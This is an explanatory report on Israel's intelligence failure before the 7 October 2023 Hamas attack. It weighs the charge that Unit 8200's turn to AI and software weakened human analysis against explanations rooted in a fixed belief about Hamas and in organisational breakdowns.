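# The October 7 intelligence failure and the critique of Israel's technology-centred military intelligence

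## What Israeli intelligence knew before the attack

Israel's intelligence services failed to warn of the attack that Hamas launched on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement, had ruled the Gaza Strip, on Israel's southern border, since 2007. The services were known worldwide for intercepting communications and had invested heavily in sensors, automation and artificial intelligence. Critics, including former intelligence officers, argue that this investment weakened human interpretation of the data collected. Others blame a mistaken belief about Hamas, or the decisions of commanders and politicians. Both sides agree on most of what Israel knew before the attack, and on when it knew it.

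The attack began at 6:29 a.m. on a Saturday, the Jewish holiday of Simchat Torah. According to Israel Defense Forces (IDF) figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, about 5,500 people from Gaza entered Israel under cover of thousands of rockets, through 114 breaches in the border fence and, in a few cases, by boat or paraglider. They killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. Wolf and Friling (2025), in *7 key takeaways from the Israeli military's report*, put the first wave at 1,154 fighters from the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. The IDF did not halt several of the main assaults until around 1 p.m.

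### Who watched Gaza

The IDF's Military Intelligence Directorate and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, shared the job of gathering intelligence on Gaza. Within the directorate, Unit 8200, then commanded by Brigadier General Yossi Sariel, handled signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The unit supplied about 80 per cent of the material that all of Israel's intelligence branches used, according to an estimate in Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 could have saved Israel from Oct. 7*. In Gaza, Shin Bet specialised in human intelligence, which comes from recruited agents and other people.

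The directorate's Research Division turned the intelligence that Unit 8200 and others collected into assessments for commanders and the government. The line between collection and assessment was blurred in practice, because Unit 8200 had experienced analysts of its own, one of whom wrote the best-known warning of 2023. Southern Command, the IDF's regional headquarters, and the Gaza Division under it were responsible for defending the border. Both had intelligence officers who read the incoming material and advised the generals who commanded the troops.

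All of them worked towards early warning, which means telling decision-makers that an attack is likely in time for them to act. Ten days after the attack, Major General Aharon Haliva, who headed the directorate, wrote to his soldiers that this was its most important mission and that they had failed in it. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes the letter. The study, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit research corporation, is one of the fullest outside accounts of the warnings.

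A barrier ran above and below ground between Gaza and the nearest Israeli villages. Hanauer and Connell describe a reinforced concrete wall six metres high that cost $1.5 billion. It carried sensors to detect movement and attempts to break through, as well as remote-controlled machine guns, which in theory let the army post fewer soldiers there. They estimate that the sensors, even in working order, would have given several minutes' notice of an assault. On October 7 the sensors gave less notice than that. According to a New York Times article published within a week of the attack and collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times* page, Hamas used drones to destroy surveillance and communications towers, then opened the barrier with explosives and tractors.

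### The conception

Israelis use "the conception" to mean a settled assumption that shapes how people read evidence. The term dates from the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into that war, traced the surprise to a conviction within military intelligence that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

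The conception in 2023 was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas did not want a large war. Some evidence supported this. Israeli officers believed that Hamas had suffered badly in the eleven days of fighting in May 2021. Hamas had since negotiated for permits for Gazans to work in Israel, which officials took as a sign that it wanted quiet. At a Defense Ministry meeting in December 2021, according to Hanauer and Connell, Haliva's predecessor as head of military intelligence spoke of the group's "growing commitment to governing". Ten days before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the head of Shin Bet agreed that the intelligence showed no sign that Hamas wanted to escalate.

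The military combined this reading of Hamas's intentions with a low estimate of its strength. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports, from the IDF's own investigations, that Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an infiltration by about 70 fighters at two places. The two beliefs reinforced each other. An officer who found an ambitious plan could dismiss it as beyond Hamas's means, and one who saw those means improving could reason that Hamas did not intend to use them.

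### Jericho Wall

Israel had been collecting Hamas invasion plans for years. In September 2016 the defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, signed a secret memorandum based on an early version of the plans. It warned that Hamas intended to carry the next war into Israeli territory, occupy at least one community and take hostages. From 2018 the Military Intelligence Directorate gathered material on a large-scale attack, but its officers judged the attack unfeasible and considered it a long-term aspiration. More detail arrived in August 2021, but Wolf and Friling note that officials did not connect it with the material they already had.

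Unit 8200 obtained the fullest version of Hamas's attack plan, a document of about 40 pages, in April 2022, according to World Israel News. Israeli officers code-named it Jericho Wall. *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a New York Times investigation from November 2023 reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes it in the most detail. The plan gave no date. It began with a barrage of rockets to drive soldiers into their shelters and used drones to knock out the border cameras and automated guns. Men would break through the barrier at 60 points on foot, on motorcycles and in paragliders. One main objective was the Gaza Division's headquarters at Re'im. Hamas did each of these things on 7 October.

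Officers briefed the heads of military intelligence and Southern Command on the document in May 2022. In July, Hanauer and Connell write, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer gave senior commanders a presentation entitled "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas", in which the officer called such an invasion "the gravest threat" that the IDF faced in defending the country. On 27 July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, who then headed the IDF's Operations Division and was in charge of Southern Command by October 2023, ordered preparations for war based on the plan. According to Zitun, nobody acted on the order.

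Officers doubted that Hamas could carry out the raid it was planning. Analysts in the Gaza Division wrote that Hamas had decided on a raid "unprecedented in its scope", yet the division called the plan a "compass", meaning that it described a goal Hamas had not yet reached. Officials assumed that an actual invasion might involve a few dozen men.

The Jericho Wall document circulated widely among intelligence officers, but accounts differ on how high it went. The Israel Hayom commentary *Israel had slam dunk intelligence on the Oct. 7 attack* says it went to everyone, so no one in the army or the government could plead ignorance. The IDF's investigators, however, found that Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of it two weeks into the war. The New York Times reporters could not establish whether Netanyahu had seen it.

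### The analyst and the camera observers

On 6 July 2023 a veteran non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom the Israeli press calls V., wrote to a group of intelligence officers about a Hamas exercise. Dozens of commandos had spent a day rehearsing while senior commanders watched. They practised shooting down Israeli aircraft, seizing a kibbutz (a communal village) and a military training base, and killing all the cadets at the base. They also used the Quran verse that opens the Jericho Wall document. V. recognised the exercise as a close match for Jericho Wall and warned that Hamas was becoming able to execute such an attack.

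A colonel in the Gaza Division praised V.'s analysis but rejected its conclusion, calling the scenario "totally imaginative" and proposing to wait patiently. "It is a plan designed to start a war," she answered, and she reminded her colleagues that the attack of 1973 had also seemed imaginary. Some of them sided with her. Her July emails corrected the estimate of what Hamas could do. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprint points out that she did not predict that war was imminent or dispute the common view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, had no interest in one.

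By late September or early October she had gone further, telling the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers that Hamas had forces trained to execute the plan as soon as the order came. In the email, which Hanauer and Connell reproduce, she compared her message to the shofar, the ram's horn that a lookout in the Book of Ezekiel blows to warn of an attack. She still had no date. Accounts differ on whether Haliva himself was warned. He visited her base on 3 October, and according to Israel Hayom her direct commander tried to alert him there, but the warning was dismissed. Haliva's office denies that anyone gave him such a warning.

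Others in V.'s unit, Unit 8200, also noticed Hamas's preparations. In the weeks before the attack they produced a report entitled "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training", which Harding (2024) summarises in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*. According to the report, Hamas was practising the capture of a mock IDF outpost, including its synagogue, communications headquarters and sleeping quarters, and planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior officers in the unit insist that they flagged the report to their seniors. IDF sources told the Israeli broadcaster Kan that the unit drew no clear conclusions from it and did not send it to the highest ranks. A junior intelligence officer in the Gaza Division came across it on 1 October and saw its importance, but discussed it only with other junior people. JNS's *IDF was aware of unusual Hamas activity hours before Oct. 7 attack* mentions a Gaza Division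 document from about three weeks before the attack that warned of at least 200 captives. This may be the same material under another name.

Separate reports came from the soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, who could see the training. In the weeks before the attack, according to Hanauer and Connell, they reported near-daily drills by men in Nukhba uniforms, mock assaults on replicas of villages, observation posts and a tank, daily drone flights along the fence, and signs that Hamas knew where the cameras were. The number of people training kept growing. One observer described men with maps who came a little closer to the fence every week, apparently looking for weak spots. The observers' superiors did not include these reports in any wider assessment, although they matched what Unit 8200 was learning from intercepted communications. Hamas killed many of the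 observers on 7 October.

A source in Gaza whom Shin Bet considered credible warned of an attack planned for the week after Yom Kippur, which fell on 25 September that year. His handlers' superiors did not pass the report up because they reasoned that more intelligence would follow if an attack were close.

### Hamas's timetable

The IDF did not learn how Hamas had developed its attack plan until the war, when it captured documents and interrogated prisoners. Hamas formed the basic idea in November 2016, drafted a first plan in July 2017 and approved it two years later. According to the IDF's reconstruction, as reported by Israel365 News, Hamas decided in April 2022 to launch the attack, was 85 per cent ready by September 2022, and agreed in May 2023 to strike on 7 October.

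Hamas came close to invading three times before October 7, 2023, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israeli intelligence noticed none of these near-invasions at the time. Hamas postponed the earlier dates at least partly to bring its forces to a higher standard, according to the military intelligence findings in Ynet's *What we've learned*.

Unit 8200 obtained the Jericho Wall plan in the same month that Hamas decided to carry it out. When the Gaza Division described the plan as the direction Hamas was heading in, Hamas was within months of being ready. Hamas had agreed on the attack about two months before the colonel advised V. to wait patiently.

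### The night of 6–7 October

The first signs of something unusual reached Israeli intelligence at about 9 p.m. on 6 October. For a long time the public knew only part of what they were. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, published further details on 4 November 2026, after the military censor had cleared them. There were at least five signs:

- Dozens of Israeli SIM cards came into use in phones across the Gaza Strip. Hamas's men would need them to communicate once they had crossed the border.
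- Hamas's rocket units made unusual movements.
- Its anti-tank forces changed their deployment.
- Senior Hamas officials were engaged in suspicious activity.
- Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief and a central planner of the attack, entered an underground tunnel that Hamas had prepared as an emergency shelter.

Intelligence officers considered each sign separately and found a reason to discount it. The usual reason, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, was that similar things had happened before, such as Hamas activating Israeli SIM cards during earlier exercises. Officers could also explain why Hamas might be nervous, because leaks from a cabinet meeting the previous week had suggested that Israel was considering assassinating the group's leaders. Even Deif's movement could seem defensive, since a commander who expects an assassination goes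 underground. Other signs were reassuring. The border had seen violent protests on many Fridays that summer, but it had been so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report.

The SIM cards caused enough alarm that Ronen Bar, the head of Shin Bet, went to his headquarters in Tel Aviv during the night, according to Israel Hayom's *The signs were there*. At 1 a.m. Shin Bet reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations but also showing restraint, according to the agency's own findings, cited by Michigan Public (2025). Shin Bet sent a small team of its operatives and police commandos south in case of a kidnapping. In a telephone consultation at about 3 a.m., Finkelman attributed Hamas's alertness to a drill or to fear of an Israeli strike, the two misreadings he had warned against in July 2022.

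Few of those involved had all the information, and senior officers in military intelligence, Southern Command and the air force each received only part of it. Haliva knew of the developments but did not join the night's consultations, and nobody briefed the air force commander. The offices of Netanyahu and the defence minister received word, but the two men's military secretaries did not wake them. Southern Command planned to step up aerial surveillance in the morning. The directorate did not issue even its lowest level of alert, and Halevi and Finkelman did not raise the readiness of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers, 157 of whom died in the fighting that day.

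## The case that reliance on technology weakened human analysis

Critics of Israel's technology-centred intelligence make three charges, which they often run together:

- **Readiness:** commanders trusted the barrier and its sensors, and so kept too few soldiers on the border.
- **Sources:** Israel overheard so much of Gaza electronically that it neglected human intelligence.
- **Analysts:** Unit 8200 handed software the work of people who understood Arabic and Hamas.

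Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

### The barrier and the soldiers behind it

Senior officers believed that the barrier made infiltration almost impossible and that the border bases therefore needed fewer soldiers, according to a New York Times investigation of October 2023 relayed in JNS's *IDF stopped monitoring Hamas handheld radios, among other intel failures*. Soldiers who survived the assault told investigators that "all our screens turned off in almost the exact same second". *The IDF's Cult of Technology*, an autumn 2024 essay in American Affairs, reports that some experts call this a cascading failure. Hamas's drones destroyed the towers, the command centres and outposts that depended on them lost contact with each other, and too few soldiers remained to make up for the loss.

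In 2019 Colonel Yehuda Vach warned in an IDF journal that the fence "creates an illusion" of safety, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure*.

The evidence for this charge is good, but trust in the barrier was not the only reason so few soldiers guarded the border. Southern Command expected a small raid at worst, so it would have posted few soldiers there even without sensors. New Lines also reports that the IDF moved three battalions from the Gaza border to the West Bank a few days before the attack.

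Trust in the barrier may also have affected how officers treated warnings. In Ynet's *Israel's failure in October stems from reliance on technology*, the media scholar Eva Berger argues that people stop trying to understand their surroundings once machines monitor them. She says commanders reprimanded the border observers for their warnings because the commanders preferred electronic and optical systems to soldiers' eyes. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), an academic article on the surprise, treats confidence in technology and disregard for the observers as mutually reinforcing. If leaders had doubted the technology, or if intelligence officers had listened to the observers, either change might have corrected the other mistake. The observers worked through cameras, so the technology did deliver the evidence, but their superiors ignored the observers' interpretation of it.

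### Intercepts, agents and the hand-held radios

Recruiting an agent is slow and dangerous, and an intelligence service that can listen to a whole territory has less reason to try. But an agent can report what people never say on the phone, including what they intend. New Lines argues that wiretaps, internet monitoring, facial recognition and drone footage gradually replaced Israel's "hard contact" with Palestinians.

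Its main example is an operation that Hamas ran from 2016 to 2018. Hamas turned a Shin Bet informant in Gaza into a double agent and equipped him with wiretaps and hidden cameras. Hamas learned from his handlers' questions what Israel did and did not know. When Shin Bet told him to sabotage Hamas's rockets, Hamas studied the instructions and later released a film about the affair. According to New Lines, Israel responded by downgrading human intelligence further and expanding Unit 8200.

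New Lines gives no figures showing whether the number of agents fell. A simpler explanation for any decline is that Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and Hamas took control two years later, which made agents harder to recruit and meet. Shin Bet also still had at least one human source in Gaza, who warned of an attack.

Critics often add that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that the unit had stopped about a year earlier, considering it a "waste of effort". Israeli soldiers later found such radios on the bodies of attackers. A month after that report, Yoav Limor wrote in Israel Hayom that the unit had halted real-time monitoring, but dated the decision to the months before the attack. He wrote that commanders at every level had approved it on professional grounds, but ultimately out of pride,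 because they believed they would always know everything.

The two accounts agree on the essential point, so the report is probably right. It is less certain what Israel would have learned from the radios. The Times suggested that they might have helped the head of Shin Bet realise at 3 a.m. on 7 October that he was not watching another exercise. Israel would probably have learned less about the decision to attack, since Hamas reportedly used wired telephones for its planning.

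The radio decision does not show signals intelligence crowding out agents, because what the unit cut was signals intelligence. Other reports point the same way:

- Because of a decision two years earlier to reduce personnel, the unit did not operate near the Gaza border overnight or at weekends, according to a report by the broadcaster Kan that Fabian, Bachner and colleagues (2023) relayed in *Top Israeli intel unit wasn't operational on October 7*.
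- One of the unit's technical systems failed on the night of 6 October and worked again only at 5 a.m., according to a Channel 12 report carried by Israel National News.
- The directorate had maintained its alert system badly, according to a report in The Times of Israel's *Military Intelligence alert system poorly maintained in lead up to October 7*. An earlier version had helped to prevent a Hamas infiltration in 2014.

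If these reports are accurate, the unit had neglected some of its listening equipment and the people who ran it, which is a different fault from relying too much on technology.

### Sariel's book

The charge that software displaced analysts centres on Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. He wrote *The Human-Machine Team* during a 2019 sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington and published it in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S."

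Sariel argued that armies collect far more data than people can read, which creates a "human bottleneck" in wartime. At the time, a Unit 8200 analyst had to confirm each target from at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it, according to a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024. Sariel wanted software to "blast open" the bottleneck. Algorithms would combine telephone locations, social media posts, drone footage and private messages to predict attacks by individuals, and would build lists of thousands of suspects. Borders would become "smart borders". He concluded that within five years such technologies could replace 80 per cent of intelligence analysts specialising in foreign languages.

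He also conceded that a machine cannot understand context, so he proposed a team in which software would handle the volume of data and people would supply the judgement. His forecast about language analysts is hard to reconcile with this concession, because supplying context is much of their work.

American Affairs objects most strongly to Sariel's claim in the book that for "(almost) every question, a possible answer can be found in the data", and that someone who finds no answer should assume that they asked the wrong question. An officer who believes this will keep searching the material already in hand when the answer may require a new source. The objection is reasonable, but Jericho Wall is a poor example of the problem because Israel already had the plan.

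Israel keeps the identity of Unit 8200's commander secret, but Sariel had left his own exposed. On 5 April 2024 The Guardian named him as the book's author. Davies and McKernan (2024), in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, explained that the Amazon edition led to a private Google account in his name, along with the account's unique ID and links to its maps and calendar profiles. Several sources then confirmed that he had written the book. The lapse let critics compare the unit's recent history with its commander's stated ambitions, but it has no bearing on why Israel missed the attack.

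### What former officers told The Washington Post

The Washington Post's investigation is the most detailed public account of how the unit changed. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. The claims most relevant here came from unnamed people.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| By October 2023, 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier | One person |
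| The unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not focus on data mining | Three people |
| An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software missed key slang words and phrases | Two former senior military leaders |
| Software could not tell when "batikh" (watermelon) was Hamas's code for a bomb | One person |
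| The emphasis on technology eroded the unit's "culture of warning" | Two former senior military leaders |

The watermelon example is sometimes attributed to the audit, but it came separately, from a person familiar with the unit's data-mining work.

The 60 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because hiring many engineers can double their share of a unit without any linguists leaving, and New Lines describes explosive growth in Unit 8200. The change also took a decade, and Sariel commanded the unit for less than three years of it. The testimony that the unit cut Arabic specialists is more direct evidence for the charge, but it doesn't include numbers.

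The former officers used "culture of warning" to mean that even a junior analyst could bypass immediate superiors and brief senior commanders. They said that the woman who had uncovered Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. This may well have mattered, but V.'s July 2023 warning did reach the Gaza Division, where a colonel rejected it. Easier access to her own commanders would have helped only if they had judged the warning differently than the colonel did.

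Another complaint was that the reports senior commanders read did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, although analysts could open a finding and see the information behind it. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official told the Post. Commanders therefore could not give less weight to findings from an algorithm known to misread slang.

The unit's best-known systems had a different purpose from early warning. The Gospel recommended targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers, and Lavender scored how likely a person was to belong to a militant group. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff who appointed Sariel, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. A system that finds launchers well may not help analysts judge whether Hamas wants a war. If these projects weakened early warning, they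 probably did so by diverting staff and the attention of senior officers. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise.

Responding to the newspaper about civilian deaths, the IDF said that its tools had made its officers' work more accurate and reduced collateral damage. An intelligence official added that an officer must approve every recommendation. The published reply did not address the claim about 7 October. Sariel and Kochavi declined to comment.

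Three of the Post's sources, cited in Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* (2024), said the unit has since recruited more Arabic speakers, some of them to evaluate its AI systems. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reported that the unit had also trained a tool similar to ChatGPT to understand spoken Arabic, using intercepted calls and text messages.

### How software can lose the meaning of a call

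Unit 8200 introduced translation software in 2014, according to American Affairs, to relieve analysts who were working around the clock. The software would process the many unimportant conversations so that analysts could concentrate on the few that mattered. Over the following years, senior officers came to see the software as a substitute for the analysts. The programs performed poorly on muffled sound and translated idioms literally. One officer in the unit put their success rate at "50-50 on a good day". Unnamed members of the unit also allege that analysts polished the output of a 2021 trial of a new system before it went for approval.

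The following illustration shows what can go wrong. The call is invented, and the unit's real systems are secret.

One evening in January, two men in Gaza speak on a bad line. The first says the watermelons have arrived and the boys must leave them closed until the guests come. The second replies with half a verse of the Quran, partly drowned out by an engine.

1. **Speech-to-text.** In one standard design, the software compares possible word sequences and keeps the one with the highest value of P(sound | words) × P(words). The first term is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that people would use those words together. Where the engine hides the sound, the second term dominates. The software therefore replaces the half-heard verse with a common greeting.
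2. **Keyword search.** A second program looks through the transcript for words such as "rocket", "explosive" and "fence". It finds none, so the call goes into storage and nobody listens to it.
3. **A longer list.** Analysts could add "batikh" to the search. Suppose that on a summer day 500 calls mention watermelons and two of them are about bombs. Someone would then have to check 250 calls for each useful one. Searching for a whole phrase would return fewer calls but miss more. If the software gets each word right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a three-word phrase right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

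A trained listener would wonder why anyone was receiving watermelons in January. She might recognise the first man's voice and know that he belonged to an anti-tank squad and had never sold fruit. She could complete the verse after hearing half of it, and remember who had last used it. The Quran verse in the exercise V. analysed was a clue of this kind.

But she could not listen to every call in Gaza, so the original 2014 plan made sense. The danger is that nobody will discover the software's mistakes unless someone checks a sample of what it has set aside. Neither American Affairs nor the Post identifies a real conversation that software misread before the attack.

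Some commentators suggested in October 2023 that Hamas had deliberately fooled Israel's algorithms, but this remains conjecture. Hamas members may have talked about avoiding war on lines they expected Israel to monitor, but such talk could deceive a human listener as easily as a program. The officers who dismissed Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan, had read it themselves.

### Why the unit came to rely on technology

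The main published critiques agree that Israel relied too much on technology, but they explain this reliance differently. American Affairs attributes it to economics and careers. In the 1990s, Israeli strategists began to argue that the army should invest where it was already ahead, above all in technology. Meanwhile, service in Unit 8200 became a route to well-paid technology jobs, which gave the unit's members a reason to adopt as much technology as possible.

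The essay calls Sariel "more a symptom than a cause". An earlier success had strengthened the reliance on technology. In 2015 and 2016 Israel faced stabbings and car-rammings by young Palestinians who belonged to no organisation. The intelligence services had no group to infiltrate and no plan to discover, so they used software to match people's online behaviour against a profile of earlier attackers. The violence subsided within months, and officials credited the method. Hamas presented the opposite problem because it had leaders, exercises and a written plan.

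New Lines argues that the root cause of the failure was political. Israel used the barrier and surveillance to avoid a settlement with the Palestinians, and Israeli companies used Gaza to advertise their products. The former head of the firm that built the fence called the territory his "showroom". In its account, contempt for Palestinians then led analysts to assume that Hamas could not organise a large operation. If so, hiring more Arabic speakers would not have been enough, because officers who held Hamas in contempt could still have dismissed what those speakers reported.

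Michael Milshtein, a former intelligence officer and an expert on Palestinian politics, is most concerned about the loss of knowledge. His criticism carries particular weight because he first made it years before the attack. American Affairs quotes him warning in 2017 that in-depth research was "on the brink of extinction" and that social media analysis and big data gave researchers "the illusion that they understand reality".

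Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026) compares the failure with that of 1973. In the Hebrew original, ynet's *בין שני מחדלים* (2026), he says that language skills and cultural knowledge declined over the half-century between the two wars, as abstract theory, attempts to turn assessment into a science and a focus on operations took their place. Reliance on machines to process information and draw conclusions came only in recent years. He cites Major General Roni Numa, who examined the handling of Jericho Wall and has criticised the use of speech-to-text in place of Arabic experts. But Milshtein attributes the failure to an extreme misunderstanding of Hamas rather than to a technical cause. He says this misunderstanding developed over years and was shared by politicians, journalists, academics and the heads of the security services.

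## Yossi Sariel's resignation and the case for other causes

On 12 September 2024 Brigadier General Yossi Sariel told the chief of staff that he would resign as commander of Unit 8200. Critics of the unit's turn to technology had focused on him because he had written a book advocating it and then led the unit. But in the parts of his letter and later speech that the Israeli press published, he explained the failure without mentioning software.

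### What the letter accepted

"On October 7 at 6:29 a.m. I did not fulfill my mission," Sariel told his soldiers in the letter, which Fabian's *I did not fulfill my mission* quotes at length. He wrote that the unit's first internal investigation had found that it compiled detailed reports on Hamas's attack plan in the years, months, days and even hours before the attack. The unit had distributed this information, but it "did not succeed in shattering" the basic assumptions of the intelligence services and the army, either inside the unit or among its partners. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation, concedes intel lapses* reports that he also admitted the unit had not found the "intelligence gold" that would have revealed the hour of the attack.

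The Jerusalem Post's *Unit 8200 commander resigns* quotes Sariel as saying that Hamas had in effect two divisions of Nukhba commandos a few minutes from Israeli communities, and that his mistake was not understanding what this required of his unit. He took full responsibility for "8200's part" in the failure, which implies that others were also responsible.

None of the passages in these three newspapers mentions translation software, artificial intelligence or the number of Arabic specialists. Sariel's description of his mistake could fit a commander who had assigned too few linguists to Gaza or one who had simply underestimated Hamas. In the published passages, he neither admits nor denies the charge that technology weakened the unit's analysis.

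Sariel had been slow to accept blame. According to JNS's *Head of critical IDF intel unit resigns over Oct. 7 failure*, in 2023 he reportedly refused to take any and said his team had supplied all the necessary intelligence. In July 2024 Channel 12 reported that he thought resigning would amount to "cowardice".

### The speech to 600 commanders

In February 2025, two weeks before his replacement was due to take over, Sariel addressed about 600 commanders gathered to review the IDF's internal investigations. He repeated that he had failed and asked for forgiveness. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Sariel invited the audience to read a 148-page report on Unit 8200's mistakes. The report also covered his own mistakes, according to JNS's *IDF Unit 8200 chief slams army brass over Oct. 7 failures*, and anyone interested could read it at the unit's headquarters.

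Most of the speech concerned the rest of the army. Sariel called the failure "a disease that spread through the military" and complained that the IDF's investigators had never asked how it spread, and that commanders and intelligence officers had never met to discuss why they had failed. He said Israel had let Hamas stay on the border, close to civilians, because "We did not see Hamas as an army." He also said Israel had expected the barrier and the intelligence units to provide security by themselves. This supports the charge that commanders relied on the barrier instead of soldiers, but has no bearing on whether software had replaced analysts.

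Sariel had an interest in spreading the blame, since a problem throughout the army would reduce his own responsibility as the commander of one unit. He complained that the entire military takes credit for victories while only "the lower ranks" are blamed for failures. But he had already resigned, and the main target of his criticism, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, was a close friend he had once served under.

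### Would tanks and drones have stopped the attack?

Sariel's boldest claim was that two orders during the night would have prevented the attack. He said that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, had identified Israeli tanks at the border and drones in the air as two things that would have deterred him. Had commanders ordered both, Sariel argued, all but one Hamas unit would have abandoned the plan, and the army could have dealt with that unit.

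An episode two weeks before the attack seems to support him. Some officers in Southern Command feared a limited raid around Yom Kippur and recommended striking first. According to the political scientist Janice Gross Stein in *Bringing Politics Back In*, the army's leaders refused but sent more infantry to the border, alerted the air force and called up reserve intelligence officers. No raid came, and one officer concluded that Sinwar had seen the preparations and "decided to wait". The IDF denies that it received any such warning or considered a strike.

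The episode is weak evidence. According to the IDF's own reconstruction, Hamas had decided in May to attack on 7 October, so the September deployment may have deterred nothing. Neither Yehoshua nor JNS gives a source for Sinwar's two conditions. Hamas had also postponed the attack before, so tanks and drones might only have delayed it.

Sariel's more modest claim, that even officers who expected only a drill should have prepared for something worse, is easier to defend. Tanks already in position would have helped the defenders whether or not they deterred Hamas. But the commanders were not solely to blame, because they left the tanks where they were partly because the Military Intelligence Directorate, which included Sariel's unit, had not issued an alert.

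### A fixed belief about Hamas

The psychological explanation is that Israeli officers had the evidence but interpreted it to fit "the conception", their belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. People readily accept evidence that agrees with a belief and look for reasons to discount evidence that doesn't.

Stein finds signs of it in how officers talked. Officials were convinced that there was "no chance" of a major ground attack. Major General Eliezer Toledano, then head of Southern Command, reportedly said there was "no such scenario in which thousands will rush into Israel" without the army stopping them. Even a 5 per cent risk would have given officers reason to keep some troops in reserve. Stein adds that the belief rested largely on Hamas having stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller Gazan group, Palestinian Islamic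 Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. Officers took this as a sign of fear, but a group saving its strength for a larger attack would have behaved the same way.

Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the Research Division, agrees that Israel had good information and misjudged its meaning. His *"הסערה המושלמת" שהביאה לכישלון המודיעין ב־7 באוקטובר* ("The 'perfect storm' that led to the intelligence failure on 7 October") says that the analysis of competing hypotheses might have helped. In this method, analysts list every plausible explanation and test each piece of evidence against all of them. The directorate used it only occasionally, and because it had already ruled out a broad ground attack, the method could not have pointed to one. For example, Hamas held its large annual exercise on 12 September in 2023, after holding the previous three in December, but the change of date did not lead the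 directorate to reconsider its view.

Shin Bet's southern region showed the same habit the night before the attack. JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7* quotes a summary that called the activation of Israeli SIM cards "not unusual" and listed a discussion for 8:30 a.m., two hours after the attack began. Brigadier General Amit Saar, then head of the Research Division, later said he could not have changed the conception in one night.

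Stein also points out that psychology can explain how a belief becomes fixed, but not why people fix on one belief rather than another.

### Warnings that nobody put together

Others put more weight on how the intelligence services were organised. Hanauer and Connell describe informal channels that carried reports to too few people, and a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent. Israel had built safeguards against exactly these problems after the surprise of 1973. Kuperwasser argues that four of them had decayed:

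- **Devil's advocate.** A special department was supposed to argue against the Research Division's assessments. Two weeks before the attack, the new head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked military intelligence to re-examine its view of Hamas. The job went to the Research Division's own head of Palestinian affairs, who saw no reason to change it.
- **Competing assessments.** At least five bodies shared responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, but they used similar information and methods. Only one concentrated on threats along the border.
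- **Written dissent.** Anyone who disagreed with the directorate was obliged to circulate a paper called "a different opinion". Nobody did so before 7 October. V., the Unit 8200 analyst, sent her warnings to a small group instead.
- **Warning signs.** The directorate once kept a list of enemy actions that required an alert even if they had an innocent explanation. To the best of Kuperwasser's knowledge, it had stopped using the list long before 2023.

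The list might have mattered most on the night of 6 October, when officers found an innocent explanation for each of five signs. A calculation with invented numbers shows what they missed by considering the signs separately. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack that night at 1 per cent, and each sign is three times as likely before an attack as before a drill. By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds of an attack by three. One sign raises the chance to about 3 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. Five signs raise it to about 71 per cent, because they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243.

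A single drill can produce several signs, so real signs are not independent and the true figure would be lower. The starting belief also matters, since an officer who begins at one in 10,000 reaches only about 2 per cent after all five signs. Better organisation could have shown officers all the signs together, but those most convinced by the conception might still have dismissed them.

Military investigators were similarly cautious. They found that the result might have been different if someone had put all the warnings on one map, according to a column by the journalist Nadav Eyal that ch10.co.il's *Revealed* summarises.

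Sariel says he reported the breakdown of one of Unit 8200's technical systems that night to Halevi and to the heads of military intelligence and Shin Bet, but according to *Bringing Politics Back In*, they did not receive the report. If they had known the system was down, they might have been less reassured by its silence.

The psychological and organisational explanations are hard to separate. Stein writes that by 2023 only three junior people remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion, because senior officers had moved staff and resources to other work. They did this because they believed that Hamas was deterred. The cuts then made it less likely that anyone would find evidence against that belief.

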